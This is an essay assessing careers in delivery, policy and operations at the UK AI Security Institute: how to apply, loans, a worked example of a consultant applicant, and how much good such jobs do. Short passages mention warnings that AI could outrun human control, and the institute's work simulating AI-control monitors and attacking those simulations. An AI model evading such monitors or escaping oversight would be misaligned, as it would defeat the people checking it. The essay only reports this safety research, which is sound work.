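Its main warning is that experienced people often apply for jobs that match their background and get rejected early, usually because they lack "context", meaning knowledge of AI safety and of what the organisation is trying to achieve. Employers tend to expect less context for more narrowly defined jobs.

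The application questions suggest that this is true even though AISI is willing to hire people with no AI experience. AISI asked applicants for the Societal Impacts job which risk to society from AI the team should prioritise, and why, in at most 250 words. A person can answer that without having trained a model or published anything, but would find it very hard to answer well without having read about the subject.

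80,000 Hours suggests starting with a reading list or a course, such as one run by BlueDot Impact, and then writing something. Several hiring managers told it that they find it easier to take forward candidates who have written about AI safety online. A book review, a response to recent news or a piece about an organisation would do, and nervous writers can use a pseudonym or send a private sample.

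For AISI, the most useful thing to write is probably a two-page briefing for an imaginary minister on a recent model test. It should cover what the researchers found, how sure they are, what the government should do, and what evidence would change that advice. This shows judgement without requiring original research, and it is good practice for the Strategy Lead task. People more interested in operations could answer a question from the Head of Business Operations application, in which AISI asked candidates to propose three projects for the institute and explain what problem each would address, what they would do, and how they would know it had worked.

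The advice on networking and freelance work is less useful for jobs at government institutes. 80,000 Hours reports that small organisations often find people through referrals and conferences, and that hiring managers think part-time contracts are underused. In a civil service competition, a referral should count for much less, and someone who has done contract work for AISI would normally still have to compete for a permanent post. Talking to staff could still help an applicant learn what a team is worried about.

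80,000 Hours also tells people with relevant experience to apply now instead of waiting until they feel like experts, because work tests and interviews teach applicants about the job. This advice seems right for AISI too, since an application takes a few hours.

### Loans, reserve lists and near misses

AISI can take civil servants on loan, and can often take staff from some other public bodies on secondment, a similar temporary transfer. In the adverts that offer loans, DSIT says applicants must get their employer's agreement before they apply. The two departments and the civil servant then settle the terms, including the civil servant's grade on return. A loan is a fairly safe way to find out whether AISI is a good fit.

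Outsiders who meet the standard but don't get the job can go on DSIT's reserve list, which may lead to a similar post, possibly at a lower grade. Candidates who narrowly miss the standard don't go on the list but may still get an offer at a lower grade. So it can make sense to apply for a job that is slightly too senior, but much less so if the application is missing an essential criterion, because the candidate is then unlikely to get an interview.

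### A consultant with two years' experience

Suppose a British citizen living in London has spent two years at a large consulting firm, mostly helping hospitals run better, and has never worked on AI. How well would they meet the requirements of two jobs advertised in August 2026, both with a London salary starting at £47,355?

The Red Team post looks promising for the consultant, who has about the right amount of experience and a background that AISI names as suitable. They would have to show that they had been responsible for something from start to finish, which can be difficult for junior consultants because they often do one part of a larger project. Introducing a new appointment system at one hospital would be a good example.

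The consultant's weak point is commercial experience. AISI wants someone who has scoped work and managed contracts or suppliers, and the adviser would manage an external budget of about £1.5 million. The consultant has mostly worked on the supplier's side, and would need to explain what that taught them about getting value from a contract. They don't need a background in AI, but they should read some of the Red Team's research before explaining why they want to join it.

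It is less clear that the consultant qualifies for the Strategy Associate post. AISI requires experience in a strategy consultancy or an internal strategy team, and improving hospital operations may not count. If the consultant has also advised a hospital's board on what to prioritise, they have a reasonable case. Their lack of AI knowledge matters less, because AISI lists that knowledge as desirable and accepts evidence of learning technical subjects quickly in its place.

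The consultant should probably put most of their effort into the Red Team application. The other one is worth sending only if their CV makes the strategy work obvious, because AISI may read only the CV.

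## How much good these jobs do

People who take these jobs to reduce the risks from AI are relying on four premises:

1. The institute changes what governments and developers do.
2. Delivery, policy and operations staff relieve a real bottleneck.
3. The person hired does better than the next candidate would have.
4. The job builds career capital (skills, contacts, knowledge and reputation) for later work.

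If the institute changes nothing, freeing up its researchers' time does no good. A person could still build career capital by learning a lot there, even if the institute achieved little.

### Does the institute change anything?

The best public evidence that AISI influences the government is a letter that its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November 2026 (AISI, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). The next day Burnham read two passages from it aloud to the Liaison Committee, where MPs question the Prime Minister. Liam Byrne, one of those MPs, posted the exchange (Byrne, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026).

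In the first passage, the directors wrote that AI companies are now using AI to build their next models and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. They said it was highly uncertain how far this will go, including whether AI could eventually build better AI without human involvement. In the second, they said they believed, though with a lot of uncertainty, that AI's abilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control it. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they also told Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof the methods will work on more powerful systems.

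Burnham called for an international agreement to keep humans in control of AI, make developers be open about risks and incidents, have independent experts check developers' work, and keep AI out of the hands of bad actors. He also set up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. AISI will publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

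It's hard to say how much of this the letter caused. Burnham told MPs that AISI had prompted his intervention, but so had conversations with other leaders and with AI companies, some of which were worried themselves. He had promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda. Byrne says a parliamentary report published a fortnight earlier had set out many of the same principles. Burnham might well have said something similar without the letter, although it gave him an authoritative text to quote. So far he has announced commitments, which developers may or may not act on.

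Irving's *Reflections on AISI* covers a longer period. He writes that he has seen many cases of technical research shaping important policy choices, and that AISI's results on Anthropic's Mythos model got wide attention in the UK and other governments. Much of the rest happened out of public view, so outsiders have to rely on his account. He thinks the range of useful things governments could do on AI shrank for a while but has recently grown enormously, which makes him more optimistic about working in government.

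Irving's evidence on developers is more indirect. When AISI started its research on AI control, no developer had such defences, so the researchers had to simulate them and attack the simulations. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitors of this kind. Irving doesn't claim that AISI was the reason, and the companies might have deployed them anyway.

Irving is a researcher, and he recommends AISI especially to people who could be research directors. His account of the institute's influence still matters to a grants manager, whose work is only as valuable as the research it supports, but it is very little evidence of how much the grants manager adds.

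Outside opinion is favourable too. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, writing in a personal capacity, call AISI "highly effective" and credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. But their source for the vulnerabilities is the annual report of AISI's own department, and they don't say how many the developers fixed.

### The September 2026 access dispute

The main objection is that AISI can't compel a company to share a model. In October 2025, the minister Baroness Lloyd was asked whether AISI would get binding regulatory functions. She replied that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

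On 1 September Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards, for approved partners only. Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release testing. In June the US government had put temporary export restrictions on two earlier Anthropic models, which essentially cut off foreign users. Anthropic said that only certain US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 and that it was working with the US government to widen access.

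On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, 2026). Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners got the models, and that the US had followed this policy with every new frontier model "because they're American companies". A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026).

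On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had changed its mind. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for this behind the scenes. President Trump's representatives and the two companies did not immediately respond to questions from Reuters, according to its report in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

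Cavanaugh and Camilleri say access returned after 17 days, which is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The disruption lasted 40 days if you count from the launch of Mythos 5.1. Butcher writes that a White House request led Anthropic to restrict that model, but it isn't clear when the White House first made the request.

The episode casts considerable doubt on whether AISI can rely on testing models before release. Anthropic appears to have complied with a mere request. A British law requiring access would end AISI's dependence on the companies' goodwill, but if Washington objected, the companies would face conflicting demands from the two governments.

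AISI would keep some of its influence if it lost access, however, because it could still test models after release, fund research and advise ministers. The dispute ended through diplomacy, and better machine-learning research wouldn't have solved it. The reports credit only Narayan, but officials presumably helped prepare the British case.

### Are non-technical staff a bottleneck?

80,000 Hours cites two surveys, its own and a grantmaker's, in which AI safety organisations found senior management and operations posts the hardest to fill. These included chief operating officer, chief of staff and senior programme manager. One expert told 80,000 Hours that good programme managers are much harder to find than researchers because fewer people are interested in the job.

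The argument for hiring such people is that they increase what the rest of the team can do. In an invented example, if twelve researchers each lost half a day a week to contracts, briefing requests and approvals, a delivery adviser who took over all of this would free six days a week for research by working five.

There are a few reasons to be sceptical of this evidence. Employers want applicants, so they have a reason to describe their vacancies as important, and AISI's promise of good operational support for researchers comes from a recruitment page. The surveys cover AI safety organisations in general and mainly concern senior posts, so they don't show that AISI struggles to hire people to process grant claims.

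AISI's behaviour suggests that it finds researchers harder to hire than non-technical staff. It pays a large allowance only to technical staff, and its department cited a shortage of technical skills when it asked for special hiring powers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call technical staff AISI's "most critical asset" and warn against overstretching them.

But that warning also supports hiring delivery staff, because researchers who are short of time benefit most from someone taking work off them. So the premise seems plausible for people who run projects inside a research team and policy staff who can remove a legal obstacle to research. It is weaker for routine operations work, which matters but which many people could do.

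### Would someone else have done it as well?

If AISI would otherwise have hired someone almost as good, the person who gets the job can't take credit for everything they do in it, a problem called replaceability.

Suppose AISI offers the Red Team job to the hospital consultant from the earlier example. The consultant would do 100 units of good per year at AISI or 30 in another job. The runner-up would do 85 at AISI or 25 elsewhere. These figures are invented and the units are arbitrary.

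| | Consultant accepts | Consultant declines |
|---|---|---|
| Work done at AISI | 100 | 85 |
| Work the other person does elsewhere | 25 | 30 |
| Total | 125 | 115 |

The consultant's counterfactual impact is 10 units, not 100. If their other option were a very good non-profit job worth 60 units, the total after declining would be 145, and accepting would reduce that total by 20.

The gain is much larger if nobody else meets AISI's standard. The post then stays empty if the consultant declines, so accepting adds 100 units and loses the 30 they would have done elsewhere, a gain of 70. If there is a one in five chance of this, the expected gain is 22 units (four fifths of 10, plus a fifth of 70). Most of that, 14 units, comes from the fairly unlikely case in which AISI can't fill the post.

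So it matters how many good candidates apply. AISI doesn't give applicant numbers in its adverts. In *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, the Federation of American Scientists, a US policy organisation, reports 3,700 applicants for an AI policy fellowship. That is a different kind of post in a different country, but it suggests that many people want to do AI policy work. DSIT also keeps reserve lists, which it would hardly need if suitable runners-up were rare.

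A job with many applicants may still lack a strong runner-up. 80,000 Hours reports that hiring managers rarely find people who combine management experience with knowledge of AI safety and good judgement. The choice of candidate probably matters most in jobs that involve a lot of discretion, such as deciding which risks a team should study or what to recommend to a minister. In a job with fixed procedures and deadlines, two competent people would do much the same thing.

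None of this is a strong reason not to apply, because applicants don't know who else has applied, and AISI can at least compare the candidates. Replaceability matters more once someone has an offer and must choose between AISI and another job that would also do some good.

### What the job leads to

Even a replaceable official might learn things at AISI that make them much more useful later. They would get to know people across government and the AI companies, and see how ministers make decisions. Irving writes that AISI staff have a lot of access to very senior decision makers who want to understand AI. 80,000 Hours argues that people in management and operations can build rare skills quickly because so few others are trying to, and that people who do well in a fast-growing field get promoted.

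There is less evidence about actual careers. Irving left AISI in 2026 for family reasons and planned to start a non-profit that would do alignment research, but he had worked at Google DeepMind before AISI and would have had good options anyway. Burnikell, the career official who became a director, is a better example for non-technical staff, though he advanced within AISI rather than by leaving. Neither case is strong evidence of what a delivery adviser could expect after three years.

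Some of what people learn may also be hard to use elsewhere. Knowing how to get a submission through a British department is much more valuable in Whitehall than at a start-up. Staff also can't show a new employer their confidential work. 80,000 Hours warns that outsiders often don't see what operations staff have contributed, whereas researchers usually have papers to show.

The UK's Business Appointment Rules can require departing civil servants to get approval for some outside jobs, so someone who has negotiated with an AI developer should check them before accepting a job there. Staff who hope to work for a developer one day may also be reluctant to annoy it, which could make them less useful while they are still at AISI.

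### The costs of working for a government

AISI pays less than the private sector, and 80,000 Hours says that experienced managers may find better-paid work outside AI safety. For someone who would donate the difference, the lost donations offset some of the good the job does. Former adviser Peter Wallich described slow clearances and rigid promotion rules, which are likely to bother ambitious people most.

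Civil servants also give up much of their freedom to speak publicly. The directors' warning about losing control of AI reached the public because Burnham asked AISI to publish their letter. If he had disagreed with it, they probably couldn't have published it themselves, and a junior adviser would have had even less say. AISI would be a poor fit for someone who wants to campaign for, say, a pause in AI development.

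All of this work depends on the government of the day. AISI has fared well so far. It has outlasted Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who set it up, and Burnham called it a "global asset" and credited Sunak. The US centre has fared less well. Its brief changed, and its staff were asked to report informally to the White House (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). Someone who joined to do one kind of work there could end up doing another.

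### The same person elsewhere

A non-profit evaluator can sometimes get access that a foreign government can't. METR, an American non-profit, assessed Mythos 5.1 before its launch, while AISI was excluded. Anthropic gave METR ten business days of access to the model, scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with a member of staff. But Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text, according to METR (2026). People who leave government for a non-profit evaluator may therefore still face limits on what they can publish.

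A delivery manager at such an organisation would probably do similar work, with the same tight timetables and negotiations over access, but would not have to brief ministers. Promotion might be quicker. 80,000 Hours knows of one AI safety non-profit that plans to grow from about 40 staff to about 80 within a year, but warns that senior people in small organisations sometimes have to do administrative tasks.

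Irving used to think that most of the safety research he cared about belonged inside AI companies, which have the best access to models. He now calls that "a bad take", because company safety teams tend to pursue a fairly narrow set of strategies, partly out of groupthink. His argument is about research and applies only loosely to programme managers. A programme manager at an AI company would be closer to the decision to delay a release, and probably better paid, but the company would have a strong interest in releasing the model.

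Think tank staff can criticise governments and publish under their own names, but they have to persuade an official to read what they wrote. At AISI, a policy adviser may be the official who drafts the advice. Someone who has original ideas and likes arguing in public would probably do more good in a think tank, while someone who is good at getting six departments to agree on a text would have little use for that skill there.
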